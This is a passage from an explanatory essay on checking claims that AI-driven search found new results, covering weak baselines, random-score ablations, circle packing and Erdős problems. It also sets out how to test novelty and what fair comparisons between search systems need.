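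The reply shows that the original network performed poorly for its kind. It doesn't support the claim about existing solvers, because the greedy method is a weak baseline. According to Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, simulated annealing, a standard random search, reaches 98.4 percent on the graphs with three links per node. Schuetz and colleagues also reported that their running time grew as about n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy method. The n^0.8 rate can't continue as graphs get larger, because reading a graph takes at least n steps.

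*What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) went further by replacing a trained neural network with random numbers. In guided tree search, the network scores each point by how likely it is to belong to a large independent set, and the search tries points with high scores first. The full system also uses classical techniques, such as shrinking the graph beforehand and improving solutions with small swaps. The table gives the average size of the sets that one version of the system found.

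| Graphs | Version of the search | Trained network | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 points | Basic | 19.88 | 19.05 |
| 50 to 100 points | With all classical techniques | 20.83 | 20.82 |
| 700 to 800 points | Basic | 37.13 | 33.69 |
| 700 to 800 points | With all classical techniques | 44.32 | 44.55 |

The neural network helped the basic search, but once the classical techniques were added it made almost no difference, and on the larger graphs random scores did slightly better. Someone who compared only the complete system with an older solver would have credited the network with gains that came from the other parts.

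Both studies are several years old and tested neural networks far weaker than current systems, but their method still applies to problems such as packing 26 circles in a square. The best known sum of radii was 2.634, from 2012, before AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve improved it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists a later AlphaEvolve run and ThetaEvolve at 2.635983, the same value ShinkaEvolve reached. When several systems stop at the same value, researchers can no longer use the problem to tell which search is better.

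The 2012 record was probably also easier to beat than its age suggests. The program that *ShinkaEvolve* evolved places the circles in a spiral, then improves the arrangement with simulated annealing and a standard gradient-based optimization routine. A general-purpose solver might have been able to do the job alone. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) gives the packing problems directly to off-the-shelf optimization software and reports improved solutions.

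In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the evolutionary part of these systems contributes. One of their baselines asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. They gave both baselines and ShinkaEvolve $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

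| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The successive batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and AlphaEvolve on four. On the touching-spheres problem, all the low-budget runs were far behind AlphaEvolve, whose budget was probably much larger. So simple sampling doesn't explain all of AlphaEvolve's results. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, which makes small differences in the table unreliable.

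Gideoni and colleagues' experiment with the uncertainty inequality, a problem about how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be, explains why the methods get such similar results. AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper searches improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three cheaper searches reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the original searches had.

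### Checking whether a result is new

Nobody can prove that a result has never appeared before. People check catalogues of records, search the literature and ask specialists. These checks are stronger evidence when researchers have studied the problem thoroughly.

A catalogue is most useful when many people have competed to improve it. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. For years, mathematicians knew of none with 668 rows. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that three researchers assisted by Claude found one in August 2026, along with matrices for the 11 other missing sizes below 2,000. The gap was famous, and a computer can check the matrix in moments.

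FunSearch's result on cap sets is secure for the same reason. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. Researchers had worked on the problem for decades, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The same paper also reports a bin-packing result, but on lists that had no record to beat.

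Lists of unsolved problems are less reliable. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, where a problem counts as open until somebody reports a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the site, but the model had found solutions that were already in print. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the ten, plus ten others for which the model found partial progress in existing papers. This literature search was useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that others had already solved.

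Formally verifying a proof doesn't show that the result is new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and a system called Aristotle translated them into Lean, which can confirm that a proof is correct. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The solution to Erdős Problem #728 held up as new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, searched for one here and found none. Liu, however, describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

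*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a community wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems. By the end of June 2026, the wiki listed 57 problems that AI had worked on without significant human help and for which nobody had found comparable literature. For another 24, people later found comparable literature. So about 30 percent of the results that looked new at first had a precedent, and later searches may raise that share.

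Similarly, when Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of the problems, most of the solutions the model found were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* counts five apparently new solutions and eight old ones, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts four and nine.

Larger results get more scrutiny. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation, and Liu reports that many consider it worthy of a top journal because the method was new. Literature searches can't settle every dispute, though. After OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their unpublished work.

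The search for earlier algorithms also has to cover closely related versions of the problem, since a reader who knew only Strassen's 49 multiplications would have missed Waksman's 46. A specialist is likely to know of such variants, which a search for the exact claim may not find.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, competing methods need the same information as the new method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. Gideoni and colleagues reached the published record in three out of three runs with this prompt, but in one out of three with a plain prompt. A rival system that started from the plain prompt would have looked less efficient even if its search was just as good.

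Published figures also combine the effects of the search method and the language model it uses. *optimize_anything* (2026) controls for the model by rerunning OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model as its own system. Such a comparison also requires knowing each system's search budget. *EvoX* (2026) matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven problems within 100 rounds, but could not compare budgets because Google has not said how many rounds AlphaEvolve used.

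Test inputs have to be separate from the ones that guided the search. Gideoni and colleagues tested systems that searched for the best way to combine several calls to a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. The winning designs' accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on new questions, partly because the search had picked designs that did well by chance on a small set. All of them did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

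FunSearch passed this part of the check because its test lists were new. But they came from the same distribution as the training lists, so the results support only a claim about that distribution. A claim about bin packing in general would have needed the kind of collection that Sim and colleagues used.

The cost of a search should include its failed runs. FunSearch found the 512-vector cap set in four of 140 attempts. If each attempt cost the $800 to $1,400 estimated for a FunSearch search, one success cost about $28,000 to $49,000. That may be cheap for a new mathematical record, which lasts. A packing rule has to recover its search cost through savings on lists like those it was trained on, compared with a rival rule that takes minutes to tune. In June 2025, Davis asked Google DeepMind to publish how much human time and computing AlphaEvolve's results had taken, and the problems on which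 it had found no improvement.

Publishing the code makes the other checks possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues published their packing rules, so two independent groups could run them on other lists and work out what the rules did. AlphaEvolve was not publicly available, so Gideoni and colleagues had to use ShinkaEvolve instead, and their results are weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve's own search.
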